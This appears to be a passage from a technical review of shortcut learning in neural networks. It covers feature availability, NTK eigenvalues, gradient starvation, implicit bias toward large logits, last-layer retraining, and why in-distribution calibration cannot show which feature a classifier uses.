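The position shortcut has the shortest description in three of the four rows. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, which relied most on position even though the similar-sentence shortcut had a shorter description. In all four multiple-choice comparisons, the models also relied most on the shortcut with the shortest description, which brings the total to seven cases out of eight. But they did not rely on that shortcut exclusively, since they did better when one of the less favoured shortcuts worked than when none did.

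### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. This definition of availability is nearly circular by itself, so the researchers controlled two properties that they expected to affect availability. Amplification is how strongly the feature's value affects the input, and nesting is the number of random non-linear layers the value passes through before it becomes part of the input.

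Most of the synthetic experiments varied amplification. Each input was a list of 100 numbers that combined two features, and the experimenters compared each network's reliance on the features with that of the best possible classifier. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks relied too much on the more amplified one. They still did so when that feature's predictivity was only 85%, if it was amplified 64 times more than the other. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer with ReLU was enough to produce it.

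In images, the number of pixels a feature covered had a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and ResNet-18 relied too much on whichever was larger. In the Waterbirds photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds with a mismatched background.

The coloured-patch result fits this pattern, but size can't explain every case. In DSprites, colour, shape and orientation all belong to the same object, yet networks relied on them very unequally. Availability is perhaps better understood as several factors than as a single measure, and Hermann and colleagues give no general rule for weighing a large but deeply nested feature against a small, plain one.

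### Eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel might combine these factors into a single number. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. It is the dot product of two gradients, one for each input, which record how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples that training fits independently, and the larger a pattern's eigenvalue λ, the faster training fits it. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate.

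For a linear classifier in the two-feature example, with all four combinations of word and face equally common, the eigenvalues are the squares of the feature sizes, 9 for the word and 1 for the smile. By the time the error in the word pattern has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in the smile pattern has fallen only to 60%.

Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to explain why ReLU networks are biased and linear ones are not. They calculate how the learned function changes when one feature becomes slightly stronger. On their data, the kernel of a linear network has only one eigenfunction (the continuous version of an eigenvector) with a non-zero eigenvalue. The learned function is always a multiple of that eigenfunction, so strengthening a feature changes the function's overall size but not its shape. A ReLU network has two such eigenfunctions, and strengthening a feature changes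 the proportions in which they mix. The difference between the network's sensitivity to feature 1 and to feature 2 then has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the more amplified one. Enough amplification can also outweigh lower predictivity. The proof assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with an approximation.

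"Unbiased" has a narrow meaning in this result. In the two-feature example, the linear network's only eigenfunction is proportional to 3 × (word feature) + 1 × (smile feature). A smiling face marked SAD has a word feature of −3 and a smile feature of 1, which gives −9 + 1 = −8, so the network answers "sad". In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, each feature was sometimes wrong, and these errors gave a linear network evidence about how to weigh the two. A network gets no such evidence when the features are perfectly confounded.

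In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) measure a feature's availability by how closely the labels it would give to a set of images line up with the kernel's eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues. When they enlarged a patch in the corner of MNIST digits from one pixel across to seven, its availability rose. In Waterbirds and in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels, and a ResNet-18 followed the shortcuts more closely. But Lim and colleagues found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the Waterbirds and CelebA results don't show that the measure could have predicted which labels the network would follow.

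A more basic problem is that perfectly confounded features get the same availability, because the labels from the word and the labels from the smile are identical on the training images. Lim and colleagues could tell features apart because their datasets contained exceptions to the pattern, typically 5%. On a fully confounded set, a developer would need conflict images to calculate separate values, and could simply test the network on those images instead.

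A large eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee a large influence after training. Lim and colleagues show that making a feature larger raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, since a large feature needs less weight to produce the same output. Learning order can also be a poor guide to final influence. In multiple-choice tests by Shinoda and colleagues, language models relied mainly on the overlap between the answer's words and the passage early in training, but by the end they relied more on a single word that tended to appear in correct answers.

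### When the intended concept is the simplest

Simplicity bias can favour the concept the developer wanted. Someone who wants to sort DSprites images by colour can use the diagonal set and get nearly perfect results. The parity experiments in *Sometimes less is more* are a less obvious case. Both types of network learned the correct rule from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings and labelled new strings perfectly, even though memorising the 8,000 answers would have fit the training data just as well.

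Marty and colleagues also tested a case in which the unintended feature was the complex one. They gave images of digits an extra column of pixels containing a watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns. The watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network could use it only by memorising the bank. Networks relied on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data and switched to the watermark only with much more. A larger bank increased the amount of data needed for the switch. The cost formula implies that the ideal compressor would never have switched if the digit, too, had predicted the label perfectly.

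Pretraining on other data can make a complex concept simpler for a particular network. In Marty and colleagues' terms, the network has already learned part of the concept, so L(p) is smaller when training on the new task begins. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports results consistent with this for versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. The experimenters trained them further on examples that fitted both a grammatical feature and a superficial one. Even the versions with relatively little pretraining could represent both kinds of feature, but only those pretrained on more than a billion words began to favour the grammatical one. Even then, the result varied considerably between pairs of features.

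## How gradient descent leaves the second feature unused

A measure of simplicity can predict which feature a network will learn first, but it doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the other one afterwards. Training usually continues long after the network has learned to use the printed word, and using the smile as well would lower the loss a little further. The smile goes unused because of how gradient descent calculates each correction to the weights.

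For the loss log(1 + e^(−yz)), the correction depends on how wrong the classifier still is. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, then 1 − p is the remaining error. In the two-feature example, each step changes the weights by

change in a (word) = η × (1 − p) × 3
change in b (smile) = η × (1 − p) × 1

where η is the learning rate. The remaining error is the same in both lines because both features feed into a single output. Once the word has brought p close to 1, the smile's weight almost stops growing too, even though the classifier has barely used the smile.

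The table shows how the weights change during training, starting from zero. The last column gives the smile's weight after the same number of steps on images with no words.

| Logit for a smiling face marked HAPPY | Remaining error | Weight on word | Weight on smile | Weight on smile without words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

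Without the words, the smile's weight would be six times larger by the last row, and it would still be growing at a reasonable rate because the remaining error would be 2.6%. With longer training, both weights keep rising slowly, but the word always supplies 90% of the logit.

That still leaves the smile with 10%, whereas in most of the experiments by Shah and colleagues the complex features had no visible effect. Layers explain at least part of the difference. In a network, a feature's influence on the output is a product of weights in successive layers. Gradient descent changes each of those weights in proportion to the others, so a feature that already has more influence gains influence faster.

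The smallest network of this kind replaces a with the product of two weights and b with the product of two others. If all four weights start at 0.1, the product is 1.98 for the word and 0.06 for the smile when the training logit reaches 6. The logit for a smiling face marked SAD is then −5.9, almost the same as for an ordinary sad image.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They were mainly interested in rare features. In their theorem, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some of them, while neither appears in the other class. Training stops once the network reaches a set confidence on every example of the class. If the second feature is in 10% of the examples and the required confidence is 99.99%, the network's confidence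 on an input with only the second feature is at most 72%. This limit corresponds to a logit of 0.92, which is the required logit, 9.2, multiplied by the feature's frequency. In a fully confounded training set, where both features appear in every example of the class, the limit is 99.99%, so the theorem does not show that the second feature goes unused.

In one experiment, researchers brightened every photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat, then trained a network to tell the two apart. It scored 100% on test photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing. The network had evidently learned little about cats and dogs that it could use without the brightness cue. The result fits gradient starvation, but it also fits the other accounts of simplicity bias, because the experiment did not vary the remaining error.

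Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. They consider a very wide network and treat its output as a linear function of its weights, the same approximation that underlies the neural tangent kernel. A standard matrix decomposition then splits the network's possible responses to the training set into separate patterns. Each pattern counts as a feature with a strength s. The response z\* is how strongly the fully trained network expresses that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

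dz₂\*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature 2.

Their main theorem shows that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of two features and the two are coupled, meaning that each example contains mostly one feature and a small amount of the other. If every example contained only one feature, strengthening one would not affect the other. The theorem also assumes two labels, the cross-entropy loss and a small penalty on large weights. Under these conditions, the trained weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples, each in proportion to its remaining error. An example that the network already classifies well using feature 1 therefore adds little of feature 2.

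The definition agrees with the arithmetic above. If the word contributed 6y instead of 3y, the smile's weight would be only 0.16 when the training logit reached 6. But the theorem does not apply directly here, because the word and the smile always occur together in the same proportion, so they form a single feature in the decomposition. These "features" are patterns in a network's responses to the training set and need not match concepts people would name.

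In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that depended on both the horizontal and the vertical position. Then they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal position. Its boundary passed very close to the points, yet its training loss was nearly zero and its confidence was high. Training for longer, switching to Adam, changing the architecture and adding standard regularisation each failed to bring back the curved boundary. The vertical position had been useful for correcting large errors that the horizontal position left on some points, and the shift removed those errors.

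Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies it to Transformers and argues that the loss curves much more steeply along directions in weight space that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning. The steeper directions dominate the gradient, so the network learns syntax first. This argument explains why the network learns the second feature slowly, but it doesn't show that learning the first feature holds the second one back, because in the paper's approximation, progress along one direction has no effect on progress along another.

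### Theorems without the linear approximation

A linearised network cannot learn new internal features because it only reweights the ones present at random initialisation. Two other theorems avoid this limitation.

Shah and colleagues analyse data with one linear feature, one "3-slab" feature and many columns of random noise. The 3-slab feature is 0 for one label and −1 or 1 for the other. They prove that a network with one hidden layer will, with high probability, classify new examples almost perfectly by relying on the linear feature. If each input has d numbers, the weights on the linear feature end up roughly √d times as large as those on the slab, or about 100 times as large when d is 10,000. The slab's weights hardly move from their random starting values. These results hold even when the gap between the labels is much narrower on the linear feature than on the slab.

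The proof assumes that only the first layer trains, while the second keeps fixed random signs. It also assumes small starting weights, at least on the order of d² examples, and only a few large training steps. The loss is the hinge loss, under which each example contributes a full-strength correction until its score passes a threshold, and none after that. The slab probably goes unused because the network starts learning it so slowly. Its values of −1 and 1 belong to the same label and cancel out on average, so at first there is almost no gradient along it. By the time one could develop, the linear feature already classifies nearly every example correctly.

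LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, train both layers with the usual logistic loss. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The intended label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, and the third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. Training goes through two main phases:

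1. The weights for both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. The third number predicts the label by itself, whereas the first two are useful only in combination.
2. The shortcut makes the network confident on nearly all the examples. Its own growth slows, and the growth of the harder feature falls exponentially as confidence rises.

As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on conflict examples. The network fails even when the data would be enough to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent.

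This theorem requires conflict examples to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. When they are more common, they keep producing large errors and push the shortcut's weights back down. In simulations with more of them, the network did learn the intended rule, although it also kept the shortcut in a separate group of hidden units. For an idealised network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the harder feature grows at the rate

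2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

This value is 0.40 when 10% of examples are conflicts and 0.014 when 0.1% are. It approaches zero as the conflicts disappear, so with complete confounding the harder feature would never catch up.

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added shortcut and tested on photographs without it. When the shortcut had a correlation of 0.95 with the label, accuracy was 58.5%. When the correlation was perfect, accuracy was 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

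### A penalty on large logits

If high confidence cuts off the signal for the second feature, limiting confidence during training might restore it. Pezeshki and colleagues propose a method called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits:

loss = sum of log(1 + e^(−yz)) + (λ/2) × sum of z²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large logit now raises the loss even when the predicted label is correct, so the strongest feature can no longer drive the error to nearly zero. In the equations for the linearised network, the terms that make one example's error affect another's cancel out.

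On the shifted points, the penalty restored the curved boundary. It also helped on handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

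The penalised network still used colour. When the experimenters erased the digits and left only the colour, both networks followed it and got about 9% of the labels right, but only the ordinary network was almost completely certain. Because the penalty limited its response to colour, the penalised network could also respond to shape, and it usually followed shape when the two conflicted.

In CelebA, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group from 40% to 83%.

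These gains are weaker evidence than they look. For the coloured digits, the experimenters chose the penalty strength with access to the test conditions, which they warn developers would not normally have. The CelebA result needed a modified penalty with four separately tuned settings. Both training sets also contained many images in which the shortcut was wrong. Only the shifted points show the penalty working when one feature was enough to classify all the training data.

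In the two-feature example, the penalty would not change the answer, because a linear classifier that starts from zero keeps its weights in a three-to-one ratio however large the logits become. If the penalty held the training logit at 1, the classifier would give ordinary images 73% confidence and label a smiling face marked SAD "sad" with 69% confidence. Its confidence would be lower on every image, so a user would have little reason to single out the conflict image.

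### Whether the network still contains the unused feature

A feature can be absent from a network's output for two reasons. The network may not compute it at all, in which case smiling and unsmiling faces with the same word may have nearly the same internal representation (feature collapse). Or the inner layers may compute it, but the last layer may give it little weight. The network then contains information that could reveal the conflict.

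To test whether a trained network still represents the unused feature, researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier, called a readout, to predict the feature from its internal activity. The readout's accuracy should be compared with that of a readout trained on a network with random weights, because such a network also preserves much of its input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) could read an object's colour perfectly from one layer of an untrained network.

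Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two features, such as colour and shape, always indicated the same label. In the trained networks, colour was always much easier to read out than shape, and shape was much easier to read out than texture. The same order held in untrained networks. In some layers, the less readable feature was even harder to read out than before training, so training had removed information about it, though a readout could often still recover part of the feature.

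Two years later, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) were more optimistic in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They retrained only the last layer on a small set of balanced images, as Vasudeva and colleagues later did with digits and vehicles. On the standard benchmarks, this worked about as well as the best specialised methods. They concluded that the inner layers usually learn the intended feature well and that the last layer gives it too little weight. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) similarly found that one leading specialised method owed most of its advantage to better weighting in the last layer.

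However, the new last layer learned from conflict images, and in most of the benchmarks the original network had also trained on some. In Waterbirds, for example, 240 of the 4,795 training images have mismatched backgrounds. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that ordinary training learns the intended feature only if it predicts the label with much less noise than the shortcut does. Under complete confounding, the shortcut has no noise, so the intended feature cannot meet that condition.

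Kirichenko and colleagues ran some tests with complete confounding. In one, every digit class had its own colour. The network scored 0% on its worst combination of digit and colour, and retraining the last layer raised this to 77.3%. In another, they removed all the mismatched images from Waterbirds. The network then scored 38.4% on its worst group of ordinary test images but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery, without any retraining. However, that network had been pretrained on ImageNet, and an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with only a new last layer. Much of the Waterbirds network's knowledge of birds may therefore have come from pretraining.

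Their most informative test used stacked images, with a zero or one on top and a second picture below. They trained one network on complete, fully confounded images and another on the digits alone, then gave both a new last layer trained to recognise the lower picture. When the lower picture was another digit, the first network reached 99% and the second 92%, so the first had learned something about the feature it did not use. The two networks did about equally well when the lower picture was a coat or dress, and also when it was a car or truck. In those two cases, the readout provides no evidence that training on the confounded images taught the network anything about the second feature. The network that had never seen a vehicle scored 61% on cars and trucks. Yunis later obtained 65% from networks trained on digits and vehicles, which is not much higher than 61%, though Yunis used a different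 network and a more powerful readout.

More recent experiments locate the loss more precisely, though mostly in pretrained networks. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of image networks in parallel, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut in 127 out of 128 cases. They then measured how many of the extra errors caused by the shortcut disappeared when only the later layers learned from clean images. Training the last layer alone on clean images removed 67% to 88% of them, depending on the dataset and network. In one vision Transformer, for instance, the shortcut raised the error rate from 3.4% to 17.5%, and the last layer accounted for 81% of the increase. Most of the rest came from the deeper inner layers. These networks started from ImageNet weights and saw a few images without the shortcut, both of which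 favoured keeping the intended feature.

For networks trained from scratch, the theorems suggest the opposite. In the proofs by Shah and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the hidden-layer weights for the harder feature (the slab, in the first proof) stay small, so the feature is largely missing from the inside of the network as well as from its output. On present evidence, an unused feature is likely to survive if pretraining supplied it, if it resembles the feature the network uses, or if the training set contained some examples where the two features disagreed. Without pretraining, a network trained on a fully confounded set may hardly represent a hard feature at all.

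Even when the second feature survives in the representation, the last layer can ignore it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* describes a test with ten fixed representations of textured digits, including raw pixels, untrained networks and large pretrained ones. Only a new linear classifier on top was trained, so training could not remove the digit from any of the representations. When texture and digit matched perfectly in the training images, the classifier averaged 98.7% accuracy on test images where they also matched and 0.5% on images where they conflicted. Retraining the last layer therefore recovers the unused feature only if the developer already has images in which the two features conflict.

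## How a slight preference becomes near certainty

As training continues, the linear classifier in the two-feature example keeps its weights in a three-to-one ratio, but its confidence that a smiling face marked SAD is "sad" rises from 92% at a training logit of 3 to 99.2% at a logit of 6. The direction of the weights, meaning the ratio between them, determines which feature the classifier follows, while its confidence depends on both their direction and their overall size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this distinction essential because late in training, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights while their direction changes only slowly.

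### From the training logit to the conflict logit

Suppose the word has strength s and the smile has strength w, so that a training image with label y has the features sy and wy. Both training combinations push the weights in the same direction, (s, w). A classifier that starts from zero therefore always has weights ks and kw for some number k. Its logit for the correct label on a training image, L, and its logit for the word's label on a conflict image are

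L = k(s² + w²)
conflict logit = k(s² − w²) = L × (s² − w²)/(s² + w²)

The strengths are squared because a stronger feature counts twice. It earns a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies a larger number.

With strengths 3 and 1, the conflict logit is 0.8L, because (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If the classifier is 99.99% confident on training images, L is 9.21 and the conflict logit is 7.37, so the classifier is 99.94% confident in "sad". The table shows the confidence on a conflict image for other strengths and training confidences.

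| Strengths of word and smile | Training confidence 90% | Training confidence 99% | Training confidence 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 85% | 97.5% | 99.94% |
| 2 and 1 | 79% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1.5 and 1 | 70% | 85% | 97% |
| 1.1 and 1 | 55% | 61% | 71% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

So confidence drops enough to reveal the conflict only when the two features are nearly equal in strength. At 99.99% training confidence, confidence on the conflict image falls below 90% only if the word is less than about 28% stronger than the smile. If L rises to 20, the word has to be less than 12% stronger.

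The conflict logit is still a fifth lower than the training logit, and a user could notice this in the idealised example by looking at the raw logits. In real photographs, some smiles are faint and some captions are small, so logits vary between ordinary images and a drop of a fifth would be easy to miss.

### Why the training logit keeps growing

The loss log(1 + e^(−L)) gets closer to zero as L rises but never reaches it, so larger weights always help a little. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what follows for linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier can label perfectly. If the learning rate is small enough, the weights after t steps are

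w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is a fixed set of weights and the remainder grows far more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The direction settles while the size keeps increasing. The same holds for more than two labels with softmax and the cross-entropy loss.

L grows logarithmically with the number of steps because the corrections shrink as L rises. In the two-feature example, each step raises L by 10 times the learning rate times the remaining error. Once L is large, the remaining error is roughly e^(−L), so each increase of 2.3 in L cuts the correction to a tenth. With a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier reaches 99% training confidence after about 100 steps, 99.99% after about 10,000 and 99.9999% after about a million. Its confidence on the conflict image at those points is 97.5%, 99.94% and 99.998%.

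The weights ŵ are the maximum-margin solution, which means the smallest weights, measured by √(a² + b²), that give every training image a logit of at least 1 for the correct label. In the example they are 0.3 on the word and 0.1 on the smile, with a size of 0.316. Using the word alone would require a size of 0.333, so the solution puts a small weight on the smile too. The classifier that gives both labels 50% on a conflict image requires a size of 0.527, two-thirds more than the minimum.

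Further training unbalances that classifier too, because the theorem holds for any starting weights. If training starts from the balanced weights 1 and 3, every step still adds three times as much to the word's weight as to the smile's. When training confidence reaches 99.99%, the classifier labels the conflict image "sad" with 93% confidence, and at 99.9999% it does so with 99.8% confidence.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The size of its last layer's weights grew from 13.6 after 50 passes through the data to 27.5 after 4,000, continuing to grow even after the training error reached zero. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the growing logits increased the loss on the remaining mistakes. A developer working with HappyFaces might not even see the validation loss rise, since a network that follows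 either concept perfectly makes no mistakes on the validation images.

### What limits the logit

L is limited because training eventually stops. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add, also limits L, as do wrong labels in some datasets. None of these changes the factor of 0.8 in the two-feature example.

With weight decay of strength λ, the weights stop growing when the pull of the data equals the pull of the penalty:

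(1 − p) × (3, 1) = λ × (a, b)

The weights therefore keep their three-to-one ratio. With a weight decay of 0.0001, confidence is about 99.99% on the training data and 99.94% on the conflict image. Raising the weight decay to 0.1 lowers these figures to 97% and 94%. *For Better or For Worse?* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) proves a more general result for linear classifiers, both with weight decay and at the maximum-margin solution. If one group of features separates the labels better than another on every example, at least half of the squared size of the weights goes to that group.

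Early stopping leaves L at the value it has reached when training stops. The ratio was already three to one after the first step, so stopping earlier gives a less confident classifier with the same preference.

When some labels are wrong, very high confidence increases the loss. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the loss is lowest at L = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which gives 95% confidence on ordinary images and 91% on the conflict image. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes how the weights diverge on separable data but converge to finite values if the loss curves upwards in every direction. In the two-feature example, even with noise, the loss stays flat when the weights change to trade reliance on the word for reliance on the smile, or the reverse, but a classifier that starts from zero never moves in that direction.

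All three also lower confidence on ordinary images, just as rescaling the logits after training would. None of them specifically flags the conflict image.

Another remedy is to change which direction the classifier favours. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same example, with feature strengths of 10 and 1 and 298 added columns of random noise. The weak feature always matched the label, while the strong one matched it in only 90% of the 1,000 training examples. The linear classifier labelled every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% when the strong feature matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used noise to fit the training examples where the strong feature was wrong, because this took smaller weights than relying on the weak feature.

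Puli and colleagues then designed losses that push all the training logits towards one value. A classifier that relies on the strong feature tends to give the exceptions smaller logits, so these losses push it towards the weak feature. In their tests, the losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in both images and text. But they only help when the training data contains exceptions. The two-feature example has none, and every classifier already gives all the training images the same logit, whether it uses the word, the smile or both.

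### Networks with more than one layer

Adding layers doesn't necessarily change the factor of 0.8. A deep linear network has several layers but no non-linear operation between them. If its layers are fully connected, gradient descent still ends up at the maximum-margin direction, according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). The outcome can change when each feature has its own chain of weights, as in the four-weight network where the smile had almost no effect on the output.

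Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, analysed such "diagonal" networks. In their two-layer version, all the weights start at the same size α, arranged so that the output is zero at first. The overall weight on a feature of strength s is then

2α² × sinh(sT)

where T increases during training and is the same for every feature. The function sinh is nearly a straight line close to zero and exponential further out. If α is large, T stays small and the network behaves like the linear classifier. If α is small, T has to grow large before the network can fit the data, and the exponential magnifies any difference in strength. Applied to the two-feature example at 99.99% training confidence, the formula gives these results for a conflict image:

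| Starting size of the weights (α) | Confidence with strengths 3 and 1 | Confidence with strengths 1.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.94% | 71% |
| 1 | 99.95% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99% |

The second column hardly changes, since the linear classifier was already nearly certain. The more important change is in the third column, where the word is only 10% stronger than the smile. Confidence there was 71% in the linear case, low enough that a user might have noticed, but with small starting weights it is 95% or 99%. An exact tie still gives 50%, but a near tie must now be much closer for the confidence to reveal it.

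With endless training, these two-layer networks would move towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the example, that solution uses only the word, so the conflict logit would equal L. Moroshko and colleagues warn that training may come nowhere near this limit in practice. On one dataset of three points, with α = 1, getting close to it required a training loss of about 10^(−434). At ordinary losses, the result lies between the two extremes and depends on the starting weights.

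Weight decay is no longer neutral in these networks. Lyu, Jin and colleagues studied diagonal networks with starting weights of large scale α and a small weight decay λ in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). The network first finds the linear classifier's solution and stays near it until a time of about (1/λ) log α. It then switches abruptly towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, although they proved only that it reaches a stationary point of that problem. In the two-feature example, this would raise the conflict logit from 0.8L towards L. In one of their experiments, a network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much longer training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%.

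For non-linear networks, theory gives stronger support for the claim that logits grow than for any particular ratio between features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues solved the training equations for a small ReLU network trained on data where all examples of a class are identical, as in the two-feature example. They found that the logit grows without limit, but no faster than log t.

More general theorems cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logit by a fixed power of c. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, for example, doubling all the weights makes the logit eight times larger. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises the main result, by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, that the weights head towards directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin.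 According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li also found that the margin relative to the size of the weights kept increasing in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. But a non-linear network can have many directions that satisfy those conditions, and they may use the features differently, so the theorems give no general counterpart to the 0.8.

A theorem by Vasudeva and colleagues shows which features a network uses in one special case. Their data have a linear feature and a second feature similar to a 3-slab, and their network has one hidden layer. Under gradient descent, every hidden unit ends up responding only to the linear feature, so changing the other feature does not change the logit. This agrees with the shuffle tests, in which logits stayed about as large when the complex features indicated the wrong class. The proof assumes a simplified loss and unlimited data.

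Adam can move the weights in a different direction. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam moves a linear classifier towards the largest margin for a given size of its largest weight. In the two-feature example, this gives the word and the smile equal weights, so the conflict logit is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5 times L. At 99.99% training confidence, the classifier would still assign 99% probability to "sad" for a smiling face marked SAD.

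Gronich and Vardi extend the result to smooth homogeneous networks, assuming that the learning rate decays and the direction of the weights converges. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that the result can fail when Adam processes one example at a time, and that on some datasets Adam then reaches the same solution as gradient descent. Batch size doesn't matter in the two-feature example because every training image gives a gradient in the same direction.

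## Why in-distribution calibration cannot reveal the choice

After long training, the linear classifier in the two-feature example is 99.94% confident that a smiling face marked SAD is "sad". A developer who has no conflict images can't test that figure directly, but can test whether the classifier's confidence is accurate on ordinary images. The usual standard is calibration, which means agreement between confidence and accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the predictions it makes at 90% confidence are right, 70% of those it makes at 70% confidence are right, and so on:

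P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

Developers normally measure calibration on in-distribution data, which comes from the same distribution as the training data. On such data, a classifier that uses only the word and one that uses only the smile can be equally well calibrated.

### Expected calibration error

Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins. They compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more images. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE). Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

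| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 90–100% | 600 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.3 percentage points, usually written as 0.033.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this measure to show that newer networks had become overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Validation images reveal this overconfidence because the network gets some of them wrong, whereas the network in the two-feature example makes no mistakes.

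### The argument

The classifier with weights 2 and 0 uses only the word, and the one with weights 0 and 6 uses only the smile.

1. On every image that can occur in validation, the two classifiers give the same probabilities.
2. Accuracy, log loss, calibration error and conformal coverage depend only on those probabilities and the correct labels.
3. Therefore all four measurements are the same for both classifiers.

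Log loss is the training loss from the two-feature example, calculated on validation images. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. The developer picks a target, such as 90%, and finds a probability threshold that the correct label reaches on at least 90% of held-out images. For a new image, the method returns every label that reaches the threshold. Conformal coverage is the share of these sets that contain the correct label.

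The table gives the four measurements, assuming that the smile determines the correct label on conflict images.

| Measurement | Ordinary images, either classifier | Conflict images, word classifier | Conflict images, smile classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Log loss | 0.0025 | 6.0 | 0.0025 |
| Calibration error | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| Conformal coverage | 100% | 0% | 100% |

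On a smiling face marked SAD, conformal prediction returns only "sad" with the word classifier and only "happy" with the smile classifier. Neither set indicates any uncertainty. With the balanced weights 1 and 3, neither label would reach the threshold, so conformal prediction would return an empty set, which would warn the user.

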